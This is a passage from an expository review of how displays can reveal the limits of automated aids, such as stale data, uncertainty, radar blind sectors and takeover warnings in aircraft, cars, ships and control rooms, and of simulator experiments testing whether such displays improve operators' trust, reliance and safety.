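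The clearest way to show a value's age is as the time since it was measured. If a display reads "Traffic 25 min old", the driver doesn't have to work out the age from a clock time. For a picture that combines several measurements, such as the cockpit weather mosaics described earlier, the cautious choice is to show the age of the oldest one. The displayed age updates continuously, and designers can add a colour change when it passes a set maximum. This makes limits caused by missing or delayed data visible, provided that the time stamps are right.

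When an object's position on a map is old, designers could replace its solid symbol with an outline, which shows that the position is less certain without making the object harder to find. Fading the symbol would make the object less noticeable as its position became less certain.

The FAA recommends briefly highlighting data that have changed after an automatic update. This helps operators find what is new, but when a feed stops, no highlight appears, and the operator would have to notice that it is missing. Some of the pilots who lost the glideslope signal took minutes to notice a missing cue. A mark showing the data's age works better if a missed update triggers it.

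Estimated and backup data need a label that is hard to separate from the value. The Royal Majesty's receiver labelled its estimates, but in letters much smaller than the position figures. A designer could instead put "ESTIMATED" in letters as large as the figures, change the colour of the figures and drop the last decimal places, which imply an accuracy the estimate doesn't have. The label also has to appear on every screen that uses the value. The equipment often switches from one data source to another itself, so it can show the label when it does.

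When the ship's system lost the satellite signal and began calculating position from speed and heading, it changed modes. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) recommends that a display always show the current mode, how the system works in that mode, and what would make it change to another. Such a display would have shown an officer that the position came from speed and heading, and would continue to until the satellite signal returned.

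A picture that mixes measurements with predictions is harder to label. Rockwell Collins' *Airbus MultiScan ThreatTrack Weather Radar Frequently Asked Questions* explains that storms over the ocean reflect about 200 times less radar energy than storms over land. The radar measures the height of the part that does reflect, then uses storm models to predict whether the top reaches the aircraft's altitude. Pilots can check the prediction by watching the storm as they approach. If it looks the same as they close from 120 to 60 nautical miles, they should treat it as being at their altitude. A lower storm's red core turns yellow, then green, then disappears from the display.

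### Showing how near a boundary is

Adaptive cruise control keeps a set gap behind the car in front, but it can brake only so hard. In 2007, Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee published a design for a display that shows drivers this kind of limit continuously, without needing a problem to trigger it. One graphic combines time headway (the gap divided by the driver's own speed), time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) and range rate (how fast the gap is changing). The graphic changes with the traffic, and its form shows when the situation exceeds what the cruise control can handle.

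A simplified calculation shows why this is useful. If the car in front keeps a steady speed, the braking needed to avoid hitting it is

braking needed = (closing speed)² ÷ (2 × gap)

Suppose the cruise control can brake at up to 3 metres per second squared and the gap is 50 metres.

| Closing speed | Time to collision | Braking needed | Share of the system's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 5.0 s | 1.00 m/s² | 33% |
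| 15 m/s | 3.3 s | 2.25 m/s² | 75% |
| 18 m/s | 2.8 s | 3.24 m/s² | 108% |

An ordinary display might show the same green car symbol in all three rows, because the sensor detects the car in front equally well in each. A bar that filled as the last column rose would show the driver the margin shrinking. A warning at 100% would come when the cruise control could no longer avoid the collision on its own.

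Displays in real cars have been much simpler. *How can humans understand their automated cars?* (Carsten and Martens, 2018) describes several lane-keeping systems on sale at the time. Tesla and BMW showed the lane markings in colour when the system detected them properly and in grey or white when it did not. On the Volvo S90 and Mercedes E-Class, a steering-wheel symbol turned from green to grey when the system was on but not working properly. Carsten and Martens thought drivers would miss such a subtle change unless they kept checking the display instead of watching the road.

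Tesla's display also drew the surrounding vehicles. This showed drivers what the system had detected, but they had to compare the picture with the road to work out what it had missed. Carsten and Martens therefore thought the display better suited to building trust than to preparing drivers to intervene.

They were also doubtful about a proposed "health bar" showing how reliable a self-driving car's technology is at the moment. A car often drove out of its lane even when its display showed that the system had found the lane markings. A bar based on whether the sensors work would have stayed full in those cases.

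A related design shows the safe operating envelope, the range of conditions in which operation is safe. The terrain display does this for height. It colours terrain yellow from 500 feet below the aircraft, or 250 feet with the landing gear down, and shifts the colours to give earlier notice during a fast descent. This shows how near the aircraft is to danger, not how near the warning system is to its own limit. But designers could show an operational design domain in the same way, with scales for speed, rain and visibility, each marked where the system stops being reliable. A scale is possible only for conditions the system can measure, and separate scales can miss dangerous combinations such as drizzle at dusk.

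### Continuous displays and threshold warnings

In a paper published in December 2025, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo set out 14 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for systems that people and machines operate together. The paper helps with the choice between these continuous displays and warnings that appear only at a threshold. For simple, fairly certain situations, they favour numbers, icons, categories and displays triggered by a condition. For complex, uncertain situations, they favour graphs and continuous data that are always on the screen. Where conditions change, they suggest a mixture or a display that adapts.

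A threshold warning suits a limit with two clear states, such as whether a database covers an area or whether a data feed is running. Fading visibility and drifting position estimates suit a continuous display, since any single threshold is partly arbitrary. Fog does not become dangerous at exactly 150 metres, and an operator who can see visibility falling from 400 metres to 200 has time to prepare.

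A continuous display makes the absence of an alert less ambiguous, because it shows the measurement the system bases its judgement on. An operator may then notice that a visibility reading of 400 metres does not match the view outside.

A continuous display helps only if people look at it, and drivers should be looking at the road. Carsten and Martens argue that even drivers with their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road should hear a warning when lane keeping disengages. In 2018, some cars sounded one, others only changed an icon, and others made a sound only if the driver's hands were off the wheel.

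The best design may therefore use both, as the terrain system does. Its coloured picture lets pilots see high ground well in advance. If the projected flight path meets terrain, the system gives a spoken caution, typically 60 seconds before the conflict, and a "pull up" warning, typically 30 seconds before. On some aircraft, the terrain picture also appears automatically with the alert, in case the pilots had selected a different display.

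Jalaeian and colleagues add a scale of "assertiveness", or how strongly a display intervenes in the operator's work. The scale runs from showing information neutrally, through highlighting and recommending, to interrupting the operator, stopping the work and taking over control. They advise designers to use as little assertiveness as the task allows, because a forceful but wrong message can badly disrupt good decisions. They class filtering as at least moderately assertive because it rests on a judgement about what is relevant, even though the operator doesn't see it happen.

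These heuristics are informed advice, but their value is still unproven. Jalaeian and colleagues drew on 120 articles and revised the list after feedback from eight practitioners and then from another 13, who used it to evaluate real designs. That process can show whether designers understand the heuristics and find them practical. Jalaeian and colleagues call for studies of how well the heuristics work in practice.

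### Showing how certain an output is

A graded alarm divides alerts by how likely they are to be true. For example, a detector might monitor 10,000 occasions, 100 of which involve a hazard. With a single sensitive threshold, it would raise 590 alarms, of which 95 are real, so an operator who responds to every alarm would usually find no hazard. Adding a stricter threshold separates the alarms with the strongest evidence from the rest.

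| Display | Real hazards | No hazard | Chance of a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red alert | 70 | 20 | 78% |
| Amber alert | 25 | 475 | 5% |
| No alert | 5 | 9,405 | 0.05% |

The graded alarm does not improve the detector, but it gives the operator a good reason to act at once on red alerts and to check amber ones before acting. The amber alerts still matter because they contain a quarter of the hazards. The FAA recommends telling users that false alarms are inevitable when hazards are rare, and a graded alarm shows them which alerts are more likely to be false.

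The terrain system's two alert levels depend on time, so they are not a graded alarm of this kind. A "pull up" warning means that the ground is closer than it was at the caution, not that the database is more likely to be right. If urgency and certainty share one set of colours, an operator cannot distinguish between a probable hazard a minute away and a doubtful one ten seconds away.

A confidence display attaches a percentage or a word such as "low" to each output, so it needs no trigger unless the designer shows only low scores. It suits limits that make some answers less reliable than others. A constant figure based on average accuracy would mislead drivers in fog, as the previous section explained. A figure for current conditions would be better, if the system could identify them. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend showing the data and methods behind an output alongside the system's confidence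 in it, which gives the operator something to check the percentage against.

For locations, designers can blur a symbol or draw a circle around it that widens as the error grows. The operator needs to know how much of the error the circle includes. If errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread, σ, in every direction, the radius that contains a share *q* of them is

radius = σ × √(−2 ln(1 − *q*))

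If a position estimate has a spread of 20 metres, a circle with a radius of 24 metres will contain the true position half the time, and one with a radius of 49 metres will contain it 95% of the time. Both circles are correct, but a user who takes the smaller one for the outer limit of the error will be wrong half the time. A wide symbol may also look like a large object, so a small solid mark inside a pale ring is clearer than a big blurred dot.

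Systems can also allow for uncertainty without showing it. Honeywell's terrain system alerts pilots who descend too low on the way to a runway. The boundary of the alert area begins a short distance from the runway, typically half a mile to two miles in the original version, depending on how accurate the aircraft's position is. The yellow band that starts below the aircraft similarly allows for errors in the altimeter and the terrain heights. These margins spare pilots a calculation during a busy approach, but pilots cannot tell from the presence or absence of an alert how accurate the position was.

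### Refusals, early warnings and handovers

An explicit refusal, such as "No route advice: flood data unavailable", is the clearest way to show that a situation is outside an aid's capability. The refusal replaces the usual output, because an operator who sees a plausible answer may overlook the caveat beside it. Missing data, a failed check or a condition the aid was not designed for can trigger the refusal.

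When the aircraft's position or other required data become invalid, Honeywell's terrain system removes the terrain picture and displays a message that the terrain function is inoperative or unavailable. The older ground-proximity warnings continue to work because they do not depend on the terrain database. A good design would also show pilots that these warnings still work, to prevent the confusion over partial failures that a few pilots reported to Sarter and Woods.

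Honeywell made one exception, for aircraft without the Peaks display. If the terrain function fails because of a position error, no message appears while the aircraft is more than 8,000 feet above the highest ground within 320 nautical miles. The *Mark V and Mark VII EGPWS Pilot's Guide* explains that this prevents the message from staying lit for long periods at cruising height. The message is of no use that far above the ground, but without it the crew may first learn of the problem while descending, when they are busier.

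A car can make a system's limits visible by not letting it switch on in unsuitable conditions. Most of the lane-keeping systems that Carsten and Martens examined would not start without visible lane markings, but fewer handled the loss of markings well once they were running. Systems also often worked on unsuitable roads, with the restriction mentioned only in the manual or a small message. Designers usually built speed restrictions into the system, however. Carsten and Martens prefer built-in restrictions because drivers don't have to remember them.

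These cars gave much more insistent warnings about the driver's own behaviour. If drivers took their hands off the wheel, a BMW 7 Series showed a yellow symbol after about four seconds, then a red one with a sound, and switched off its steering assistance after 25 to 40 seconds. A Mercedes E-Class eventually braked to a stop in its lane. The designers evidently could get a driver's attention, but on some models they did not use such warnings when the automation itself dropped out.

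If a car lets its driver stop watching the road, refusing to continue at the boundary of where it can drive leaves the driver too little time to take over. Carsten and Martens recommend that such cars announce that they will not be able to cope, give the reason and count down to the moment when the driver must take over. A map can trigger this warning before a motorway ends. At 30 metres per second, a driver who needs 20 seconds to put down a phone and understand the traffic must get the warning at least 600 metres before the boundary.

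The FAA recommends basing early warnings on estimates of how long the user needs to adjust, while accepting that some failures come without notice. For example, a driving system can't use a map to predict that sun glare will blind its camera around the next bend. The system may be unable to give a countdown before such a failure, so it needs a safe response that doesn't depend on the driver reacting in time.

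### Letting operators check for themselves

None of these designs can mark a limit that the system has not detected. Jalaeian and colleagues argue that displays must still reveal where a system's picture of the world is wrong "even when the automated system is unaware", and they propose showing its output next to the evidence. For example, software might interpret mud on an autonomous vehicle's sensors as obstacles on a clear road. Operators may believe the obstacle symbols unless they can also see the mud in the camera image.

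Another suggested design shows which data are available to both the person and the system, to only one of them, or to neither. Data that only the person has, such as the weather in Cardosi and colleagues' example, are the most useful to an operator looking for the system's limits.

The FAA standard calls for the evidence to be as prominent as the aid's conclusion, because people may then be less inclined to accept the conclusion without checking. A camera image two menus away, or in a corner at a quarter of the alert's size, would meet the standard's rule on access to source data but not its rule on prominence. The operator can check the evidence at any time, but nothing prompts them to do so.

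Pilots can use ground echoes to check whether a storm is weakening their weather radar's beam. Hammack advises them to tilt the antenna until the radar picks up the ground at the far edge of the display. If ground echoes still appear behind a storm, the beam is getting through and the picture of the storm is accurate. If they disappear, the storm may be stronger or extend further than it appears. But many modern radars automatically remove ground echoes to give a cleaner picture. Pilots then can't make this check unless they switch to manual control, so an attenuation mark is more important on these radars.

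Manual control can also help users tell whether a system has hidden something or failed to detect it. In automatic mode, the Airbus radar described by Rockwell Collins hides storms whose tops are more than about 6,000 feet below the aircraft. Other storms, at 10,000 to 20,000 feet, may not appear because they do not yet hold enough water to reflect the beam, though they can still cause a bumpy ride. A pilot who sees a cloud through the window but not on the screen can switch to manual and point the antenna at it. If an echo appears, the automatic mode had probably hidden the storm; if not, the radar may be unable to detect it.

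This check requires skill and time, and Rockwell Collins recommends automatic mode for every phase of flight because of its safety features. At night or in cloud, the pilot may also see nothing outside that would prompt the check. If the automatic display included a small counter of hidden storms, pilots could see that it was filtering, though the counter could not include storms the radar had missed.

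### A collision-warning screen, before and after

A fictional ferry has a radar screen that warns of collisions. For each nearby vessel, the software calculates the closest point of approach, which is how near the two will pass if neither changes course or speed. The screen sounds an alarm if that distance will fall below half a nautical mile in the next 12 minutes. Otherwise it shows a green banner that reads "NO COLLISION RISK". In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) propose showing the closest point of approach on the chart for people who supervise autonomous ships.

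One hazy afternoon the screen shows six triangles and the green banner. The ferry's mast blocks the radar in a ten-degree sector off the right side of the bow. Two miles out, this sector is about 650 metres wide, enough to hide any vessel in the bay. One triangle represents a fishing boat that entered the sector 90 seconds ago. The radar has not detected the boat since, and the software has been moving the triangle along its last known course at its last known speed of ten knots. The bay also has kayaks, whose echoes are too weak for this radar to detect.

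| What the officer needs to know | Before | After | Trigger for the new indication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the radar is blocked | Black, like open water | Grey hatching marked "RADAR BLOCKED" | None: it is always there, based on measurements made at installation |
| How old the boat's position is | A normal white triangle | A cross where the radar last detected the boat, a growing amber ring and "LAST SEEN 90 s" | Three missed radar sweeps, with one tone after 30 seconds |
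| How near the boat will pass | "0.6 NM" | "0.6 NM IF COURSE UNCHANGED" | The same three missed sweeps |
| What the radar cannot detect | Nothing | "KAYAKS NOT DETECTED: KEEP LOOKOUT" | The ferry enters waters that the chart marks as a kayaking area |
| What the all-clear covers | "NO COLLISION RISK" in green | "NO ALERT: 5 CURRENT TRACKS, 1 OLD" in white | Any change in the number of current or old tracks |

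When the hatching shows a blocked sector, the officer can respond by changing heading. The sector turns with the ship, so a turn of about ten degrees can bring the hidden water into view, if there is room. The hatching also shows why the radar lost the boat, which the officer might otherwise blame on a fault.

The amber ring, centred on the last detection, shows how far the boat could have gone since then. At ten knots, the boat covers a quarter of a nautical mile in 90 seconds, so the ring has that radius. If the boat could do 20 knots, the ring would need to be twice as wide. The designers chose a single tone instead of the collision alarm and left the decision to the officer. If the collision alarm sounded whenever a boat anywhere in the ring might come within half a mile of the ferry, it would go off for many harmless boats in a busy bay.

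The new screen also has a camera view the same size as the radar picture, and a button that shows the raw echoes. The camera may pick up a kayak that the radar misses, but haze shortens the camera's range, so the screen shows the current visibility beneath the image.

The kayak message is the weakest part of the redesign. The software cannot detect kayaks, so the message depends only on the ferry's position and is the same no matter how many kayaks are out.

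## Do operators decide better when limits are displayed?

The ferry's new screen shows the officer much more about the radar's limits than the old one, but the officer may not decide any better with it. They might overlook the grey hatching, or study the screen for so long that they miss a kayak outside the window. Researchers test whether such displays help by giving some operators an aid that shows its limits and others the same aid without that information, usually in a simulator, and comparing the two groups' decisions.

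### What counts as better

The experiments measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse. Stated trust is how much operators say they trust the aid, often as a percentage. Appropriate reliance is judged from behaviour, such as whether a driver switches the automation off when it is failing and leaves it on otherwise. Takeover speed is the time between a failure or takeover request and the operator's first action on the controls. Joint performance is how well the person and the aid do together, measured by results such as stalls, collisions and near misses.

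An improvement in one outcome does not guarantee an improvement in the others. A driver may take the wheel within a second but swerve into the next lane. Another may say they trust a car less after seeing how it copes with fog, but keep reading their phone at the same moments as before. Joint performance matters most for safety, and the other outcomes mainly help to explain it. Higher trust is not a benefit in itself, since a driver can trust a car too much.

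Many of the experiments also test situation awareness, meaning how well operators grasp what is happening around them and what will happen next.

### Pilots with an icing aid

Ice on an aircraft's wings can make it stall, meaning the wings stop producing enough lift. Ice on the tail can cause a different kind of stall that requires nearly the opposite response, so a pilot who follows a wrong diagnosis can make things worse.

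Sarter and colleagues compared how pilots handled in-flight icing with no aid, with a status display that describes the problem, and with a command display that tells the pilot what to do about it. Both displays helped when their information was accurate, but when it was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid. The harm was greatest with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

Showing operators when the aid might be wrong could reduce that harm. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an icing aid that used a neural network. One group knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other saw continually updated information about its confidence.

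Pilots with the updated information had significantly fewer icing-related stalls than pilots without it. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more closely.

If a pilot knows only that the aid is right 80% of the time, the best policy is to follow it every time, which means being wrong in one case out of five. A current confidence score lets the pilot treat the doubtful cases differently.

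The reversals suggest that pilots took a low confidence score as a reason to trust the aircraft's behaviour over the aid's advice. Pilots cannot tell from the score which response is correct, but they can soon see from how the aircraft behaves whether the one they chose is working.

Both groups had the aid and knew it was fallible, so the benefit probably came from the case-by-case information and not just from a reminder that the aid makes mistakes. But the result may not apply to most pilots, because instructors are likely to know more about unusual stalls, and 28 approaches gave them far more practice with the aid than a pilot would normally get in a short period.

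### Drivers whose cruise control cannot brake hard enough

The cruise-control display described in the previous section, a shape that changes with the gap to the car in front, helped with one kind of limit but not another. Seppelt and Lee (2007) tested it in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible* by randomly assigning 24 drivers from Iowa City, aged 25 to 40, to drive with or without the display. Each driver completed four 20-minute drives in a simulator, two of them with cruise control available.

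In the heavy-traffic drives, the car in front sometimes braked at about 0.9 g, roughly three times as hard as the cruise control could. Drivers with the display braked sooner and more often when this happened, and kept a longer gap. They had no collisions, while the drivers without the display had five in total.

Seppelt and Lee calculated that a difference in collisions this large would arise by chance about one time in 40 if the display had no effect. That probably overstates the evidence, because there were only five collisions. If each was equally likely to occur in either group, all five would fall in the same group one time in 16. One driver may also have had more than one of them. The braking results are more convincing because they depend on many more events.

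The results on reliance were mixed. The two groups used the cruise control about equally while it was working properly, so the display did not discourage drivers from using it. Seppelt and Lee also sorted 163 driver takeovers into clusters. In one cluster, drivers took over in traffic before the hardest braking began, and drivers with the display made nine of those 11 takeovers. Across all 163, however, the share of safe takeovers did not differ significantly between the groups.

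The rain drives tested a different limit. The radar lost the car in front for up to five seconds at a time, and the cruise control then sped up as though the road were clear. The display made no significant difference to drivers' braking in the rain. One reason is that drivers could see and hear the rain and tended to avoid using cruise control in it, with or without the display, so they met few failures that the display could have helped them handle.

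The design may also have been at fault. The yellow shape faded towards grey as the rain got heavier, and froze when the radar lost the car in front. Seppelt and Lee concluded that the fading hid the freezing. The cue was faintest when the aid had no data. Pilots had much the same problem when the glideslope bars disappeared.

*Keeping the driver in the loop* (Seppelt and Lee, 2019) reports a simulator study in which 48 drivers had either ordinary warnings or continuous information about how close the cruise control was to its limits. Carmakers already fit warnings, so this is a more demanding test than a comparison with no display. Drivers with the continuous information relied on the system more appropriately, acted before failures more often and understood the system better. In a second experiment, a display that combined sound and pictures did better than sound or pictures alone.

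Heesen's *Uncertainty feedback as component in the interaction design for highly automated vehicles* reports a simulator experiment with 50 participants. Those who received information about the automation's uncertainty had more accurate mental models than those who received conventional alarms, and they adjusted their trust.

### Safer takeovers that are no faster

A driver using cruise control still has to watch the road. Displaying the system's limits might matter more in a car that lets its driver look away, though that driver is less likely to see the display.

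Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, had 34 volunteers sit for 20 minutes in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway at 70 miles per hour. During the drive, the volunteers searched for a target among distracting items on a tablet. Fog came and went, reducing visibility from about 1,000 metres to about 90 at its thickest.

One group also had a dashboard display of a beating heart. Its rate rose from 50 beats per minute in clear air to 140 in the thickest fog, and the screen flashed red at each increase. The designers chose a heartbeat because they expected drivers to understand it without much explanation, since people's hearts beat faster under stress.

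The automation failed once, when it came up behind a stopped vehicle in thick fog. Both groups received a takeover request seven seconds before the car would have hit it. Drivers with the heartbeat display took over after 2.1 seconds on average and those without it after 2.4 seconds, a difference that was not statistically significant.

However, the takeovers were safer with the display. The time to collision at the most dangerous moment averaged 2.8 seconds with it and 1.6 seconds without it. Drivers with the display also swerved less sharply. Their peak sideways acceleration was 1.6 metres per second squared, compared with 2.5 without it.

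Drivers with the display had a longer average time to collision, by 0.77 standard deviations. If the results in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen driver with the display would have a longer time to collision than one without it in about 71% of pairs. But 34 drivers are too few for a precise estimate. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.5 standard deviations, so the true benefit could be anything from trivial to very large.

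The display seems to have had its effect before the takeover request. In the last 40 seconds before the request, when the fog was thickest, drivers with the display shifted about 22 percentage points of their viewing time from the tablet to the road. The other drivers did not significantly change where they looked. Earlier in the ride, when the experimenters froze the simulation without warning and blanked the screens, drivers with the display also answered more questions about the traffic correctly.

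This preparation was valuable because a driver who looked up from the tablet when the request came would have seen only fog and the nearest traffic. At 70 miles per hour, a car seven seconds from a stopped vehicle is about 220 metres away, more than twice as far as the drivers could see in the thickest fog.

Louw and colleagues found the reverse pattern in a study that varied how much drivers could see while the car was driving itself. Drivers who could see less resumed control more slowly but began to avoid the collision no later than the others. Their timing depended on how fast the danger was approaching. Together, these results show that takeover speed is a poor measure of safety, since a designer who measured only speed would have concluded that the heartbeat display did not work.

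Two other driving experiments from 2013 used simpler displays. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) showed drivers an uncertain-looking face on the instrument panel when a situation was unclear. When the automation failed, these drivers had a longer time to collision than drivers without the face. They also knew more about the system's fallibility. In the other experiment, which Kunze and colleagues describe, Helldin and colleagues showed the car's reliability as a row of seven bars. Drivers with the bars took over faster, even though they had spent more time looking away from the road.

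Several of these driving experiments produced gains on some measures and none, or losses, on others.

| Experiment | Better with the display | No better, or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Seppelt and Lee (2007), heavy traffic | Speed and frequency of braking; collisions | Share of takeovers that were safe |
| Seppelt and Lee (2007), rain | Speed of answering spoken questions | Braking |
| Helldin and colleagues | Takeover speed; time available for other tasks | Stated trust, which fell |
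| Kunze and colleagues | Time to collision; swerving; awareness of traffic | Takeover speed; effort, which rose; progress on the tablet task, which fell |

### Why trust rises in one experiment and falls in another

Stated trust is the least consistent of the four outcomes. It rose with the uncertain face and fell with the seven bars. *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025) lists other conflicting results. In a 2022 experiment by Peintner and colleagues, trust fell whether the display used bars or percentages. In a 2021 experiment by Colley and colleagues, a detailed display of what the car had detected improved people's understanding but did not significantly change their trust.

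Jansen and colleagues suggest that the bars may have lowered trust because they gave no reason for the uncertainty. That is plausible, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because a worried face gives no reason either. The face may have helped because people tend to place more trust in machines with human features. Kunze and colleagues expected a similar effect from their heartbeat display but found none. They cite earlier research in which only obvious human features, such as faces, had this effect. If that is right, some of the extra trust in the 2013 experiment may have come from the face rather than from a better understanding of the automation.

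Average trust is a poor target. One driver might trust a car 60% in all weather, while another trusts it 90% in clear air and 30% in fog. If half their driving is in fog, their average trust is the same, but only the second driver's trust helps in deciding when to watch the road. Researchers use the term "resolution" for how sensitive trust is to changes in what the automation can do.

The heartbeat display improved the resolution of drivers' trust, which rose and fell with the visibility. Drivers without the display faced the same conditions, but their trust was about as high in thick fog as in clear air.

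Most of these experiments lasted less than a day. Over three days, Jansen and colleagues showed 50 people videos of real drives each morning and evening, as if they were commuting in a self-driving car. Computer-vision software outlined the vehicles, pedestrians and signs in the videos, and put an icon above each pedestrian to predict whether they would cross. The software's uncertainty was visible in its mistakes, such as outlines that did not fit or a cyclist labelled as a pedestrian.

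Passengers' trust and perceived safety both rose over the three days, though they had mixed reactions to inconsistent labels on pedestrians. They had no decisions to make, so the study provides no evidence about reliance, takeover speed or joint performance. The rise may also have occurred because people often become more comfortable with a ride after taking it several times.

### What a display costs in attention

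Drivers with the heartbeat display took over more safely but completed fewer search tasks than the other group, even in clear air, when the display showed the least uncertainty. They looked at it for about ten of the 80 seconds before the takeover request. They also reported significantly more effort, and particularly disliked having to keep checking for changes.

The drop in search tasks matters even if takeovers are safer, because people buy a self-driving car largely so that they can do something else on the way. Kunze and colleagues doubted that drivers would keep up the effort over months in which the car drove safely, and recommended displays that people can notice without looking straight at them.

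The cruise-control display, by contrast, left drivers with more spare attention. Drivers in that experiment also had to answer spoken questions about restaurants. When driving in rain, those with the display took 2.9 seconds on average to answer, compared with 4.1 seconds for those without it, and the drivers with the display were no less accurate. The difference in traffic was similar but narrowly missed statistical significance.

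Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. Searching a tablet competes with looking at a display, while listening to questions does not. The cruise-control display also took over part of the drivers' existing job by showing the gap to the car in front, which they had been told to keep at 1.5 seconds. The heartbeat gave drivers something extra to monitor, and its only use was to tell them when to look up.

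### Control rooms and ships

Researchers in nuclear power and shipping have mostly tested a broader idea called automation transparency, which means showing operators what the automation is doing and why. A transparent display may show the automation's limits, but it also shows a lot of other information, so if operators do better with it, the limits may not be the reason.

Skraaning and Jamieson (2021), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed crews in full simulators of nuclear power plants. In the first two, the displays showed the workings of automation that managed individual parts of the plant, such as controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions, and the crews' performance seemed to confirm the benefits of transparency. The third experiment, in which the automation carried out procedures that operators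 would otherwise perform and had its own displays, did not fit this pattern.

The exception matters because much recent interest in transparency concerns this more independent kind of automation. A display can easily show that a controller is holding a valve half open, and the operator can compare that position with the flow through the pipe. It is harder to show at a glance where a program is in a long procedure, what it has assumed and what it will do next.

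Results from a plant simulator can also depend on the task. In *Providing Operator Support During Monitoring for Unanticipated Events Through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues compared the usual diagrams of pipes and pumps with "ecological" displays, which show the physical relationships that govern a process, such as the balance between water flowing in and out. The ecological displays gave licensed operators a marked advantage in monitoring for events that nobody had anticipated, but made no difference in other types of task.

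That result is encouraging for limits that an aid cannot recognise, like the leak hidden by the pump. An average over all the tasks would have understated the displays' usefulness. An operator facing a familiar problem can rely on training and procedures, so extra information about the process helps less.

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret information from a system that steers a ship clear of collisions and shallow water. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that how much the system revealed about itself affected the navigators' situation awareness and task performance but not their mental workload. Because their task was to interpret the system's information, the experiment is better evidence about understanding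 than about whether ships would pass each other more safely.

The dissertation also includes a systematic review of research on transparency, and van de Merwe concludes that giving operators insight into a system's reasoning is an important condition for safe supervision. Reviews and meta-analyses have linked transparency to more accurate use of automation, without slower decisions or a greater perceived workload. However, drivers reported extra effort with the heartbeat display, so at least some designs do add to perceived workload.

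The answer depends largely on what researchers measure. In their review of 100 studies on autonomous ships, Zhang and colleagues recommend combining trust ratings and awareness tests with measures of behaviour and performance. The driving experiments support this advice, because ratings alone would not have shown most of the displays' effects.

### Something to fall back on

Knowing that an aid may be wrong helps only if the operator can do better than following it. In the earlier example of selective prediction, the model gave 1,000 answers. It was right in 770 of the 800 cases above its confidence threshold and in 130 of the 200 below it. An operator who decides those 200 cases instead must get more than 130 right to improve on the model.

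Suppose the cases are medical scans, and the program shows an answer for every scan but marks the 200 doubtful ones "low confidence". A doctor accepts the unmarked answers and judges the marked scans without the program's help.

| How the doctor handles the marked scans | Right out of 200 | Right out of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the program anyway | 130 | 900 |
| Judges them alone, right 80% of the time | 160 | 930 |
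| Judges them alone, right 65% of the time | 130 | 900 |
| Judges them alone, right 50% of the time | 100 | 870 |

If *h* is the doctor's accuracy on the marked scans, *a* is the program's accuracy on them and *n* is how many there are, the change in the number of correct answers is

change = *n* × (*h* − *a*)

The mark is equally accurate in every row, and the doctors who judge the scans alone all respond to it in the same way, yet it helps one of them and harms another. A doctor's overall accuracy is also a poor guide to *h*, because a scan that is hard for the program may well be hard for the doctor too.

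Low-confidence answers still contain information, since 65% of them are right. A doctor who weighs the program's doubtful answer against their own reading may do better than either would alone. This is a reason not to withhold such answers, even though a refusal is the clearest way to show a limit. *Feeling Uncertain*, a driving-simulator study from Delft University of Technology, offers some support for this. A tactile display signaled to drivers how uncertain the car's sensor information was. The drivers understood the signals and used them when needed, which extended the assistance system's operating range.

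Whether operators had evidence of their own also helps explain the other results. In the fog experiment, drivers could have learned everything the heartbeat showed by looking through the windscreen, but the heartbeat prompted them to look. In the heavy-traffic drives, drivers could check the cruise-control display against the car braking in front of them.

In the rain, drivers could not confirm a sensor failure by watching the car in front because, as Seppelt and Lee point out, the failure had nothing to do with what that car was doing. Rain made a failure more likely but did not show drivers when one was happening, so they depended on the display, which was hard to read at that moment. Likewise, pilots in unfamiliar icing conditions were especially vulnerable to bad advice because they had less knowledge of their own to check it against.

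People seem to want to check what a system displays against what they can see. Jansen and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Woide and colleagues in which a picture of the vehicles a car had detected built trust only when people could compare it with the road. Showing vehicles that did not exist undermined trust.

The operator also needs time to use the evidence. The officers on the Royal Majesty had more than a day to compare the GPS with the Loran-C, so a clear indication that the GPS had lost its satellites could have come hours late and still prevented the grounding. A driver with seven seconds to act needs such an indication before the emergency begins.

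### Short sessions and perfect displays

The participants in these experiments were often well qualified, and included instructor pilots, licensed reactor operators and working navigators. The drivers in the fog experiment had held a licence for 11 years on average, though at least one had held it for only a year. The short sessions are a bigger concern than the choice of participants, because most of the drivers used a new display for only minutes or hours.

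Failures were also far more frequent than in real life. Seppelt and Lee programmed 44 failures into each 20-minute drive with cruise control, or one every 27 seconds on average. Even one failure in 20 minutes, as in the fog experiment, is frequent. A commuter who uses automation for 40 minutes on each of 250 working days uses it for 10,000 minutes a year. If it failed once a year, failures would be 500 times rarer than in the fog experiment.

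This could bias the results in either direction. Seppelt and Lee argue that their experiment may understate the display's benefit. After months without a failure, drivers without a display would probably pay less attention than they did in the simulator, so a display would help them more. But drivers with a display may stop looking at it over those months. A 20-minute experiment cannot show which effect is larger.

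The drivers were also prepared in ways that the public is not. Those in the fog experiment first practised for 30 to 40 minutes, including several emergency manoeuvres, and were told that the automation could fail. Those in the cruise-control experiment knew exactly how hard the system could brake. They were also told to stay 1.5 seconds behind the car in front, which may have made them quicker to notice when the gap shrank. In each experiment, both groups had the same preparation, so it does not explain the differences between them, but those differences might be larger or smaller among untrained drivers.

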